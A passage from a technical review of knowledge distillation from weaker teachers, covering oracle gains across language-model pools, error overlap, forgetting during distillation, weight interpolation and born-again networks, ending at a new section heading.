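Chen's tests were small, with 480 and 200 questions, and the 95% intervals for the two gains are 2.7 to 6.2 points and 7.5 to 15.5 points. Even so, most of the gains in the table are far above the 2% to 5% typical of image classifiers, though they measure something different. An oracle gain counts every question that the best model misses and at least one other model gets right, so it combines the contributions of the whole pool, including models almost as good as the best one. The gain for any single pair can't be larger than this total, so on Chen's easier mix, none of the other 14 models can have been right where the best model was wrong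 on more than 4.4% of all questions.

Pairwise figures don't determine the gain from a large pool either. Chen tested 67 models on problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, and 5.2% of the problems were solved by none of them. That is about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models, although it rests on only 17 problems. Some questions are hard for every model, so adding more models helps less than the pairwise figures suggest.

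Multiple-choice questions inflate the gains further. On MMLU-Pro, the best model was wrong on 15% of questions, and at least one of the other 14 was right on about 80% of those. If those 14 models had guessed at random among ten options, at least one would have been right 77% of the time. Real models do not guess independently, and many of their correct answers must reflect knowledge, but random guessing alone would produce a similar oracle gain.

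The 20 small models in *LLMRouterBench* show the effect of guessing more clearly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the best model scored 59.3% and the oracle accuracy was 97.0%. Twenty random guessers would have an oracle accuracy above 99%. A lucky guess is very unlikely on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The best model scored 78.9% on AIME and the oracle accuracy was 87.8%, a gain of 9 points, compared with 38 on GPQA. Chen also gave models the GPQA questions without the options, and for 12.7% of the questions, no model was right.

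Large gains can also appear where guessing rarely works, as on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions without answer options. The best of the 13 flagship models answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, while 85.1% were answered correctly by at least one of the 13. Different models seem to have retained different facts from pretraining.

Li and colleagues also calculated what a router would score if it used the single best model for each dataset. It would score 73.1% with the small models, which accounts for 5.1 points of the 23.6-point gain, and 69.2% with the flagship models, which accounts for 3.2 points of the 19.7-point gain. These parts of the gain come from strengths across a whole dataset, so lucky answers to individual questions have little effect on them. The rest depends on which model is right on each question and mixes knowledge with luck. Routers have recovered little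 of it.

Language models usually draw their answers at random from their output probabilities, so the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. To measure how much this matters, Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each of nine models to each of 5,000 questions, and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were correct. The oracle accuracy, which is the share of questions that at least one model gets right, fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so sampling luck explains little of it. Other kinds of luck remain, because a model that is guessing may still choose option B on every attempt, and B is sometimes correct.

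Grading errors can also look like complementary knowledge. If a strong model gives the right answer in a form that the grading program cannot read, and a weaker model gives it in the expected form, the program wrongly records a positive flip. Chen's first grading program misread long answers, which put one model's accuracy off by 26 points and the average model's by 5. Chen then regraded all the answers with a better program.

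### One weaker language model against one stronger

Figures for single pairs of models are much scarcer, but accuracies alone can give a lower bound. If the weaker model scores higher on a dataset, the share of questions it gets right and the stronger model gets wrong must be at least as large as its lead. In *LLMRouterBench*, Qwen3-8B has the highest average among the small models, at 68.0%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, averages 47.5%. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B leads by 21 points on MBPP and by 15 on HumanEval, two sets of short programming exercises. With each of the 15 datasets counting equally, it must be right where Qwen3-8B is wrong on at least 2.4% of questions. This is close to the 2% floor for ImageNet teachers that are also about 20 points behind, and the true rate is probably higher.

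Part of the 2.4% may come from formatting. Qwen3-8B does much worse on the easy problems but leads by 40 points on LiveCodeBench, which has harder ones, so it may be losing marks on the easy problems for how it presents its code.

A more direct figure comes from Goel and colleagues, who repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. When both were fine-tuned on true labels, the supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy and the larger models 86.3%. At least one of the two was right on 89.2% of the test examples, so the supervisor alone was right on 2.9% and the larger model alone on 10.0%.

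The supervisors were thus right on about 21% of the stronger models' errors, almost the same share as for ViT-T and ViT-S. BERT-Base was right on 4.5% of examples where BERT-Large was wrong, with a smaller accuracy gap. When one weaker model is compared with one stronger model, the known rates are in the low single digits for both language and images. The much larger oracle gains come mostly from having many models in the pool.

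The 2.9% is also hard to interpret as knowledge. The tasks offer only two answers, so a coin toss would be right on half of the strong elicited model's errors, or 6.9% of the examples. A supervisor that scores 79.2% has clearly learned the task, but it does worse than a coin toss on these errors because it makes most of the same mistakes. Seed noise could also produce a rate this high, as it did for BERT-Base. To show knowledge that the larger model lacks, the supervisors would need to correct more of its errors than a second fine-tuning run of the same model does.

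### Whether errors overlap more as models improve

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to compare pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

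When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate. In a regression on the Helm data, the rate was about 60% for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two models each one standard deviation above average. On the Hugging Face data, the increase was only about 5 percentage points.

This measure leaves out positive flips because it counts only questions that both models get wrong. Two models could give the same wrong answer on every question they both miss and still correct each other on many others. The measure still matters because a teacher reinforces the student's mistake when it gives the same wrong answer, and at least casts doubt on it when it gives a different one.

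Goel and colleagues measured similarity with CAPA, their score that takes all questions into account. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, both on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain the trend. Greater certainty in the stronger models could also raise CAPA, but the trend held with other similarity measures, and Kim and colleagues found a rise without using probabilities.

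Both effects reduce what models can learn from each other, but higher accuracy does much of the work. For two models with the same accuracy $a$ and error consistency $\kappa$, the definitions give

$$r_+ = a\,(1-a)\,(1-\kappa)$$

If two models are each 60% accurate and have an error consistency of 0.4, each is right while the other is wrong on 14.4% of all questions. For two models with 90% accuracy and an error consistency of 0.6, the rate is only 3.6%. Most of that drop comes from the higher accuracy, which would lower the rate to 5.4% even if error consistency stayed at 0.4. But in both pairs, each model is right on 36% of the questions the other gets wrong. A better student therefore makes fewer errors that a teacher could help correct, but the teacher may be just as likely to help with each one.

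These numbers are for models of equal accuracy. Goel and colleagues also compared models within the same accuracy group, so their trend does not directly measure what happens when the student improves and the teacher stays fixed. In that case, if the student learns to answer new questions without forgetting old ones, the positive flip rate cannot rise, because each newly correct answer either removes a positive flip or is to a question both models had wrong, which leaves the rate unchanged.

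Choosing a teacher with a different base architecture or developer from the student's can slightly reduce the overlap in their errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Chen found a smaller difference among the 15 newer models. On the easier mix, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same developer and 0.46 if they didn't. On MMLU-Pro there was almost no difference, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.38.

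## Why plain distillation from a weaker teacher damages a trained student

Plain distillation cannot identify the images on which a weaker teacher is right and the student is wrong. The student therefore copies the teacher's wrong answers along with its right ones, and it can also start making mistakes on images that both models had right.

### The pull towards the teacher

Suppose a classifier has only three classes and produces the same outputs for two photographs, one of a cat and the other of a fox.

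| Class | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Fox | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The student answers "fox" for both photographs and the teacher answers "cat", so the cat photograph is a positive flip and the fox photograph is a negative flip. The last column is the slope from Hinton and colleagues at temperature 1, which is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training raises the student's score for "cat" and lowers its score for "fox" by the same amounts on both photographs, which corrects its answer on the cat photograph but spoils its correct answer on the fox photograph. Reverse KL has a different slope, but it also depends only on the two models' probabilities.

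Distillation pulls the student toward the teacher even when both models predict the same class. If the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.70, the slope is 0.25, and training makes the student less certain of a correct answer. The student's prediction on that image stays the same, but a smaller disturbance can now change it.

Adding the true-label term changes the target. At temperature 1, with $q$ for the student's probabilities, $p$ for the teacher's, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the combined slope is

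$$\lambda(q_i - p_i) + (1-\lambda)(q_i - y_i) = q_i - \big[\lambda p_i + (1-\lambda) y_i\big]$$

This is the same as training on one blended target. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target for the fox photograph is 0.60 fox, 0.35 cat and 0.05 dog, so "fox" has the highest value again. For any $\lambda$ below 0.5, the correct class has the highest target on every training image, however wrong the teacher is. If the only problem were that the student copies the teacher's mistakes on the training images, a low enough $\lambda$ would solve it.

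### Gains and losses for ViT-S and ViT-T

Based on the counts from Jain and colleagues, if ViT-S imitated ViT-T perfectly, it would correctly classify 4.6% of the images that it previously got wrong and misclassify 7.9% that it previously got right, a net loss of about 3.4 points.

Real students stop well short of perfect imitation, so the outcome depends on which answers they pick up on the way. Let $g$ be the share of positive flips that the student learns and $l$ the share of negative flips that it loses. Let $f$ be the share it loses of the images both models had right, and $h$ the share it gains of the images both had wrong. Then, in percentage points,

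$$\text{transfer gain} = 4.6\,g - 7.9\,l - 70.9\,f + 16.6\,h$$

If we ignore the last two terms, ViT-S breaks even only if its rate of learning positive flips is about 1.7 times its rate of losing negative ones. Plain distillation gives no reason to expect such a difference. A student that copied the teacher on 30% of each kind of flip would lose about one point.

The $f$ term has by far the largest multiplier. If ViT-S forgets 1% of the images that both models classify correctly, it loses 0.7 points of accuracy, about 15% of the most it could have gained from ViT-T.

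### Forgetting through shared parameters

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse too many requests, sets out a formula by Ren and Sutherland for how a training step on one input $x$ changes a model's predictions on another input $x'$. For small steps it is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x)$$

Here $\pi(x')$ is the vector of the student's class probabilities for $x'$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the trained input $x$, which in distillation equals the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. The matrix $K$ measures how much parameter changes that move the logits on $x$ also move the logits on $x'$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities. The formula includes neither the teacher's output for $x'$ nor the correct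 label, so training on $x$ can change the student's answer for $x'$ even if both models had it right.

A third photograph, also of a fox, is not in the training data. The student gives it 0.45 for fox, 0.40 for cat and 0.15 for dog. Distillation on the earlier fox photograph pushes the student towards "cat". To change the student's answer on that earlier photograph, training must close a gap of $\ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69$ between the fox and cat logits. On the third photograph the gap is only $\ln(0.45/0.40) = 0.12$. If this gap shrinks more than 17% as fast as the gap on the earlier photograph, the student will answer "cat" on the third photograph first. The teacher classifies the third photograph correctly, but this doesn't prevent the error because training never uses that answer.

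Spillover of this kind can also correct errors, and without it no network would learn anything about new images. But a trained student has many correct answers to lose. ViT-S classifies almost four images correctly for every one it gets wrong, and a disturbance corrects an error only if it happens to move the answer to the one correct class out of 1,000. Language models trained from scratch have less to lose, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers can improve them.

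### Results for trained ImageNet classifiers

Roth and colleagues tested plain distillation on 400 pairs, matching each of 20 students with each of 20 teachers. The models' accuracies ranged from about 72% to 87%. Each student trained for 20 epochs, or full passes, on 130 images per class, a tenth of the ImageNet training set. For most students, fewer than 40% of the teachers raised the student's accuracy, even though many of the teachers were better than the students they taught.

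Poorly chosen settings do not explain the damage. In a preliminary search on 33 pairs, Roth and colleagues found that the average transfer gain was negative at all four learning rates they tried, from 0.01 down to 0.00001. Adding a true-label loss raised the median share of helpful teachers only slightly, to just above 40%. The values of $\lambda$ in that search were 0.5 or lower, so at temperature 1 the correct class has the highest target probability for practically every training image. Copied mistakes on the training images therefore can't account for all the damage.

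They repeated the test with eight students and four teachers on the full ImageNet training set. The table gives each student's transfer gain in percentage points, with accuracies in brackets.

| Student | SWSL-ResNeXt101 (84.3%) | VOLO-D2 (85.2%) | ResMLP-36 (79.8%) | CoaT-lite-mini (79.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (84.6%) | +0.23 | +0.41 | −1.10 | −1.57 |
| XCiT-P16 (82.9%) | +0.95 | +1.40 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
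| ResNetV2 (82.8%) | +0.34 | +0.11 | −0.23 | −0.56 |
| PiT-B (82.4%) | +1.16 | +1.42 | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Mixer-B16 (82.3%) | +0.32 | +0.22 | −0.64 | −1.07 |
| SeNet154 (81.2%) | +0.38 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| ResMLP-24 (80.8%) | +0.58 | +0.43 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| PiT-XS (78.2%) | +0.54 | +0.43 | +0.14 | −0.71 |

The teacher was weaker than the student in 15 of these pairs, and the student got worse in 14 of them, by 0.6 points on average. The exception is ConvNeXt with SWSL-ResNeXt101, a teacher only 0.3 points behind it. ConvNeXt lost 0.51 points on average over its four teachers, but that average includes a gain of 0.41 and a loss of 1.57. A student's average alone may not show that the harm comes almost entirely from the weaker teachers.

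The students lose much less accuracy than they would if they imitated their teachers perfectly. CoaT-lite-mini is 5.5 points less accurate than ConvNeXt, so a loss of 1.57 points is less than a third of the gap.

PiT-XS lost 0.71 points when distilled from CoaT-lite-mini, even though that teacher was almost a point more accurate. Perfect imitation would have raised the student's accuracy, so forgetting is a likelier cause than imitation. Roth and colleagues found clearer evidence of forgetting when they trained students on three teachers in turn. XCiT-P16 gained 1.31 points from its best teacher alone but only 0.48 from all three in sequence, about the same as the average of three separate transfers. If the student had kept what it learned from each teacher, it should have gained more than 1.31 points.

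The researchers also tried contrastive distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's embeddings instead of its output probabilities. Students learned about as much from their teachers as before but forgot far more of what they already knew. So a method that reduces forgetting need not reduce how much the student learns.

### Signs of damage and what to log

The first sign of damage is a drop in the student's accuracy on held-out images, but this drop doesn't show how much the student learned and how much it forgot. A transfer gain of −0.5 points could mean that the student learned 0.5% of the images and forgot 1%, or that it learned 4% and forgot 4.5%. A better method of choosing what to learn could help more in the second case, because in the first the student learned little worth keeping.

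Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the two directions separately. Their forgetting score is the share of questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and their backward transfer score is the share that went from wrong to right. Backward transfer minus forgetting equals the transfer gain. For multiple-choice questions with $k$ options, they subtract the flips that guessing alone would produce in each direction:

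$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{before}})(1-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

For a model that scores 80% on four-option questions both before and after training, this is 1.3%, which matters when the real effects are a point or two. The correction is only a rough guide because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options.

Researchers can measure $g$, $l$, $f$ and $h$ directly by recording whether the teacher, the original student and the new student are each right on every held-out image. A large $l$ suggests that the student is copying the teacher's mistakes, and a large $f$ suggests that changes to shared parameters are making it forget. Roth and colleagues published changes in flip rates for their selective method but not for plain distillation, so it remains unclear how much each cause contributes.

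*Practical Insights into Knowledge Distillation for Pre-Trained Models* (Alballa and Canini, 2024) uses a coarser measure, counting a rise in accuracy on a class as learning and a fall as forgetting. This helps spot a class that the student has stopped predicting, but gains and losses within a class cancel out. If a student learns to classify ten fox photographs and forgets how to classify ten other fox photographs, the learning and forgetting scores are both zero.

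SeNet154's loss of 0.07 points could easily be noise. If 5% of 50,000 test images switch between right and wrong during training, the choice of test images alone gives the transfer gain a margin of error of about ±0.2 points. A control run with the same learning rate and number of steps, but with the teacher's weight set to zero, shows how much of the change comes from further training alone.

Keeping a language model's full answers is also useful, because a model can appear to have forgotten facts when it is only not following the required answer format. Harmon and colleagues found models that did this, for example by giving a number when the question asked for a letter.

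### Temperature and teacher weight

Roth and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.1 limited the damage from weaker teachers, but it also limited the gains from stronger ones. The distillation formula suggests why. With the factor $T^2$ included, the slope is $T(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)})$. For the fox photograph, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the slope on "fox" from 0.40 to 0.10. Suppose instead that both models answer "cat", the student with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the teacher with 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The same change in $T$ then cuts the size of the slope on "cat" from 0.10 to about 0.0001, because at the lower temperature both models put almost all their probability on "cat". A low temperature nearly stops training where the models agree and weakens it elsewhere, but it still treats positive and negative flips the same way.

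Roth and colleagues report that a smaller teacher weight $\lambda$ works better with weaker teachers and a larger one with stronger teachers, but no single value suited all their pairs. Alballa and Canini got better results by tuning $\lambda$ and the temperature separately for each pair. They trained ten copies of one network on different parts of CIFAR-10 and distilled between all 90 ordered pairs, with five ways of dividing the data. At the usual settings, $T=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, weak teachers often lowered the student's accuracy. After tuning, even weak teachers could raise it, generally with lower temperatures and a $\lambda$ below 0.5.

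Their result is less of a contradiction than it looks. Each of their models had seen only part of the data, so a weak teacher could pass on information about images that were new to the student, whereas the classifiers in the 400 pairs had all trained on ImageNet. The smallest $\lambda$ they tried was 0.1, which leaves 90% of the weight on the true labels. Without a run at zero, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the teacher. Tuning also requires separate labelled sets for choosing the settings and measuring the result, since the best of many runs will look good partly by luck.

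In tests by Roth and colleagues, label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, did somewhat better than a plain true-label loss. The median share of helpful teachers rose to 54%, but weaker teachers still consistently lowered accuracy, and stronger ones helped less than before.

### Fewer steps

Stopping early limits how far the student can move from its starting point. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) uses a weaker teacher only at the start of training and stops distilling once the student overtakes the teacher. This speeds up learning for students that start out worse than the teacher. A trained student that is already better than its teacher would get no distillation, because it meets the stopping condition before the first step.

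A developer could instead check accuracy after every epoch and keep the most accurate version, which may be the original model. This avoids a measured drop in accuracy but doesn't improve it. Plain distillation failed at all four learning rates, the smallest a thousandth of the largest, which suggests that lowering the learning rate isn't enough.

### Weight interpolation

The most successful of these remedies holds the student's parameters near their original values. Roth and colleagues kept two copies of the student. Distillation, combined with a true-label loss, updates the fast copy $\theta^{\text{fast}}$ in the normal way. At regular intervals, the training program moves the slow copy a small distance towards it:

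$$\theta^{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \tau\,\theta^{\text{slow}} + (1-\tau)\,\theta^{\text{fast}}$$

The best settings were $\tau = 0.9999$ with an update every second step. After $n$ updates, the original student still has a weight of $\tau^n$ in the slow copy, which is 90% after 1,000 updates and 37% after 10,000. With this method, the median share of helpful teachers rose to about 80%, and the average transfer gain became positive using the same settings for all pairs.

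*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) uses interpolation to reduce regressions when developers update a model. It also reports that averaging the parameters of several new models reduces regressions as much as averaging their outputs, but requires running only one model.

Interpolation has been less reliable when done only at the end of training. Harmon and colleagues mixed the parameters of three trained language models with those of their original versions. Even a small share of the original parameters made two of the models perform worse, while the third improved slightly but still forgot a moderate amount. They suspect that the trained and original versions had drifted too far apart for mixing to work. The slow copy in the ImageNet experiments follows the student throughout training, which may be why it avoids this problem.

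Even where interpolation works, it restricts useful and harmful changes equally. In the three-class example, full imitation would move the gap between the "fox" and "cat" logits from 0.69 in favour of "fox" to 1.25 in favour of "cat". The student's answer changes to "cat" after about 36% of that movement. If interpolation allowed only a third of it, the student would still answer "fox" on both photographs, keeping its correct answer on the fox but failing to correct its answer on the cat.

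This matters most when the teacher's knowledge is narrow. A weak teacher may be worth copying on only a few related classes, so the student needs to change a lot on those classes and hardly at all on the rest. A single value of $\tau$ can't provide both, and Roth and colleagues found that interpolation worked poorly for such specialised knowledge. It also limited how much students learned from much stronger teachers. They avoided both problems with selective transfer, which restricts the images on which the student follows the teacher and leaves the student's parameters free to change.

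## When a weaker teacher helps a student trained from scratch

Unlike the trained ImageNet students, a student that starts from random parameters has nothing to forget. If its loss also includes the true labels, it can end up slightly better than the same model trained without a teacher, even when the teacher is weaker. Researchers have found such gains in language and image models, but it is less clear that they come from the teacher's knowledge.

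### Distillation during pretraining

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Taiming Lu and Zhuang Liu tested whether weaker language models can teach stronger ones. They pretrained 24 teachers, combining four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters with six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. It learned to predict both the true next token and the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1, with a weight $\lambda$ on the teacher's part of the loss. They tried six values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 1 for each teacher. The baseline was the same student trained on the same text in the same order with $\lambda = 0$.

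They measured accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks, and also perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A model with a perplexity of 12 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens, so lower is better. They computed perplexity on held-out text from the training collection (in-domain) and on 11 other collections, including code, news and court cases. The table gives the relative improvement over the baseline with the best $\lambda$ for each measure, where a minus sign means that the student got worse.

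| Teacher size | Teacher's training tokens | In-domain perplexity | Perplexity on other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 10B | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B | 30B | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B | 50B | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 1.7B | 10B | −1.4% | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| 1.7B | 50B | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B | 300B | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8.0B | 30B | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
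| 8.0B | 300B | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The first four teachers are weaker than the student, and the best weight for each was 0.2. Lu and Liu did not try a smaller weight, so one might have worked better. The student also needed the true labels. When the loss came entirely from the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, in-domain perplexity got 32% worse and accuracy fell by 4.5%.

The strongest teacher was not the best one for the student's accuracy or its perplexity on other text. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for small language models fine-tuned on mathematics solutions written by 15 larger ones. Using a score based on the student's gradients to choose the teacher improved student performance by up to 7.4% over choosing the most accurate teacher.

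### Is the gain larger than noise?

The 1.3% accuracy gain from the 0.7B teacher with 30 billion tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. Lu and Liu averaged the percentage changes on the 15 benchmarks, which gives low-scoring benchmarks a lot of weight. On CommonsenseQA, the student went from 18.9% to 20.6%, which counts as a 9% improvement even though random guessing would score 20%. The baseline was also close to guessing on MMLU and ANLI, and these three benchmarks account for nearly all of the 1.3% gain. The distilled student did worse on the four benchmarks where the baseline beat guessing by more than 20 points, losing 2.1 points on ARC-Easy and 1.9 on HellaSwag.

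Averaged in the ordinary way, accuracy rose by about 0.2 points from 40.1%, which could be chance. One of the 24 teachers, the 1.7B model trained on 50 billion tokens, had the same size and amount of training as the baseline student but a different random seed. It scored 39.9% without any distillation, so two ordinary runs differed by as much as the apparent gain. Lu and Liu also chose the best of several weights using the same benchmarks they reported, which favours lucky results.

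Perplexity is steadier. Across the 11 other collections, the twin's perplexity differed from the baseline's by less than 0.2% on average. A student distilled from the twin improved on every collection, by 3.5% on average, so that gain is probably real. The 0.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens gives the best evidence that a weaker teacher can help, because it saw no more text than the student and still improved the student's perplexity on other text by 1.6%.

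A twin of the student, meaning another training run of the same model, was a better teacher, though. Lu and Liu repeated the comparison with students of 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and on all three measures every smaller teacher trained on the same number of tokens helped less than a twin did. The result held when they trained all the models on 300 billion tokens and when they switched to a different architecture. The smaller teachers may still have some knowledge of their own, since their extra errors also reduce the total gain. But the gains alone are no evidence of it, because a twin produces larger ones.

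A student's gain from its twin could also come from transferred knowledge. In these experiments the seed also determined which text a model was trained on, so the twin had probably been trained on passages that the student had not. Experiments on image classifiers avoid this problem because the teacher and student normally train on the same images.

### Soft targets as regularization

Regularization is any change to training that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely, so that it does better on new ones. Label smoothing is a simple form. Its target is the blended target for distillation at temperature 1, with the teacher's probability $p_k$ replaced by an equal share for each of the $K$ classes:

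$$(1-\lambda)\,y_k + \lambda\,\tfrac{1}{K}$$

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) uses the similarity between distillation and label smoothing to explain why bad teachers can help. At high temperatures a teacher's probabilities approach $1/K$, so even a teacher that has learned very little provides some smoothing.

A weaker network can improve a stronger one through distillation, which usually runs the other way. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 has 75.9% accuracy when trained alone and 77.3% when it also learns from MobileNetV2, a small network with 68.4% accuracy. A barely trained teacher can also help. A ResNet-18 stopped after one epoch, with 15.5% accuracy, raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 points for a fully trained ResNet-18.

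Their most telling experiment used no trained teacher. They wrote a target by hand that gives the correct class 99% probability and divides the rest evenly among the other classes, then softened it with a temperature of 20 or more. With 100 classes and a temperature of 20, the correct class gets about 1.6% and each other class about 1.0%. This target adds no information to the labels. The table shows the gains on CIFAR-100 in percentage points.

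| Source of soft targets | MobileNetV2 (68.4% alone) | ShuffleNetV2 (70.3% alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained ResNet-18 | +2.67 | +1.71 |
| ResNet-18 after one epoch | +2.27 | +1.48 |
| Earlier copy of the student | +2.58 | +1.89 |
| Target written by hand | +2.50 | +1.75 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | +0.94 | +0.49 |

For these two students, having a real teacher made almost no difference to the total. The hand-written target also did much better than ordinary label smoothing, though neither contains information about which classes look alike. So beating ordinary label smoothing doesn't prove that a teacher passed on knowledge, since a different form or strength of smoothing might have done equally well.

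Regularization does not fully explain why distillation helps. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that distilled students beat students trained with label smoothing in experiments. It also reports that label smoothing can make a teacher more accurate but its students worse. If students only needed soft targets from a reasonably accurate source, the students of those teachers should have been at least as good as before.

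### Born-again networks

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained new students to copy teachers of the same design. On CIFAR-100, one DenseNet teacher had 82.3% accuracy and its student had 83.3%. The average gain across four DenseNets of different sizes was about one percentage point.

The students did this without a separate true-label term, and adding one made them slightly worse. Image classifiers of this kind typically get nearly all of their training images right, so the teacher's output already puts the highest probability on the true label almost every time, and the teacher makes its mistakes on images that it never labels for the student. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that their language models did need the true labels because those models fit their training text much less closely.

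They also tested which part of the teacher's output matters. In one version, they kept the teacher's highest probability in place and randomly shuffled the others among the remaining classes. This preserves the teacher's confidence but destroys any information about which classes look alike. The average gain fell from about 1.0 to 0.4 points. In another, the students trained on true labels alone, with more weight on images the teacher was confident about, and the average gain was only 0.1 points.

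So roughly 40% of the benefit remained without information about similar classes. The estimate is imprecise because the effects are small compared with the noise. Two students trained with different seeds from the same DenseNet teacher differed by 0.66 points.

Furlanello and colleagues also trained the 82.3% DenseNet design from weaker teachers of a different design, Wide-ResNet.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Change from training alone |
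|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 70.0% | 75.1% | −7.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 74.7% | 81.5% | −0.8 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 79.1% | 82.5% | +0.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 80.9% | 83.2% | +0.9 |
| Identical DenseNet | 82.3% | 83.3% | +1.0 |

A bad enough teacher can still harm a student trained from scratch. As in the language-model experiments, no weaker teacher did better than the identical one, though the best did almost as well.

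### Different runs learn different features

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains how a teacher no better than its student could still pass on knowledge. A network can recognise most photographs of cars by their wheels, headlights or windows. Once it has learned one of these features, it classifies most of the photographs correctly, and those photographs then contribute little to the loss. The remaining photographs, in which that feature is hidden, are too few to teach the network a second one, so it memorises them. Which feature it learns depends on its random starting parameters.

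"Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning" gives an example with two classes and two features per class. In 80% of images both features of the correct class are visible, and in the other 20% only one is, with either equally likely to be missing. The images also contain a faint trace of one feature from the wrong class, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye. A network that learns one feature per class gets 90% of new images right. An ensemble of many such networks covers all the features and gets every image right.

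Distillation can transfer the missing features through images that the student already classifies correctly. Suppose an image shows a car with a faint trace of a cat feature. The ensemble's outputs for car and cat are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, while a student that has not learned that cat feature produces 2 to 0. To match the ensemble, the student has to learn to detect the cat feature. It could not learn this from the image's true label, which is just "car".

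A single teacher of the same design should transfer about half as much. For each class, the student has a 50% chance of learning a different feature from the teacher's on its own, in which case it ends up with both. Its error rate should therefore halve, from 10% to 5% in the example. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks and artificial data with the same structure. A network trained alone has an error of about $0.5\mu$, where $\mu$ sets the scale of the error. A student of one teacher of the same design has an error of at most $0.26\mu$, and a student of a large enough ensemble at most $0.01\mu$.

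Their experiments on real images only partly fit the theory. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 scored 71.7% alone, 73.1% after learning from another ResNet-34, and 73.7% after learning from an ensemble of ten that scored 76.9%. The theory predicts this order, but the ensemble's student recovered well under half of the ensemble's advantage. In a second test, combining ten networks that had each learned from the ensemble raised accuracy only 2.0 points above their average, compared with 5.2 points for ten networks trained on labels. This would be expected if the ensemble's students had learned many of the same features, although regularization could also make networks more alike.

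The theory covers teachers and students of equal strength. The same mechanism could work with a weaker teacher if it had learned a feature that the student would otherwise miss. According to the theory, a student gains real knowledge from a twin, though any other training run might supply it.

### Help with the start of training

A weaker teacher can also make a complicated model easier to train. *Knowledge Transfer Pre-training* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) used a simpler network without recurrent connections to teach recurrent networks, which process speech as a sequence, to recognise speech in noisy recordings. The teacher classified 45.2% of short slices of held-out speech correctly, compared with 51.9% for a one-layer recurrent network trained on true labels. But that recurrent network got 13.6% of whole words wrong, compared with 11.4% for the teacher.

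Tang and colleagues first trained the recurrent network on the teacher's probabilities alone, then switched to the true labels. The network finished with 54.2% of slices correct and 10.7% of words wrong, better than the teacher on both. They argue that soft targets give a smoother loss, which leads the student to a better starting point for ordinary training. But the teacher was weaker only on slices, so it may also have passed on something useful about whole words.

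This schedule differs from a constant $\lambda$ because the teacher has no influence during the second stage, when the student can unlearn its mistakes.

### Controls that separate the explanations

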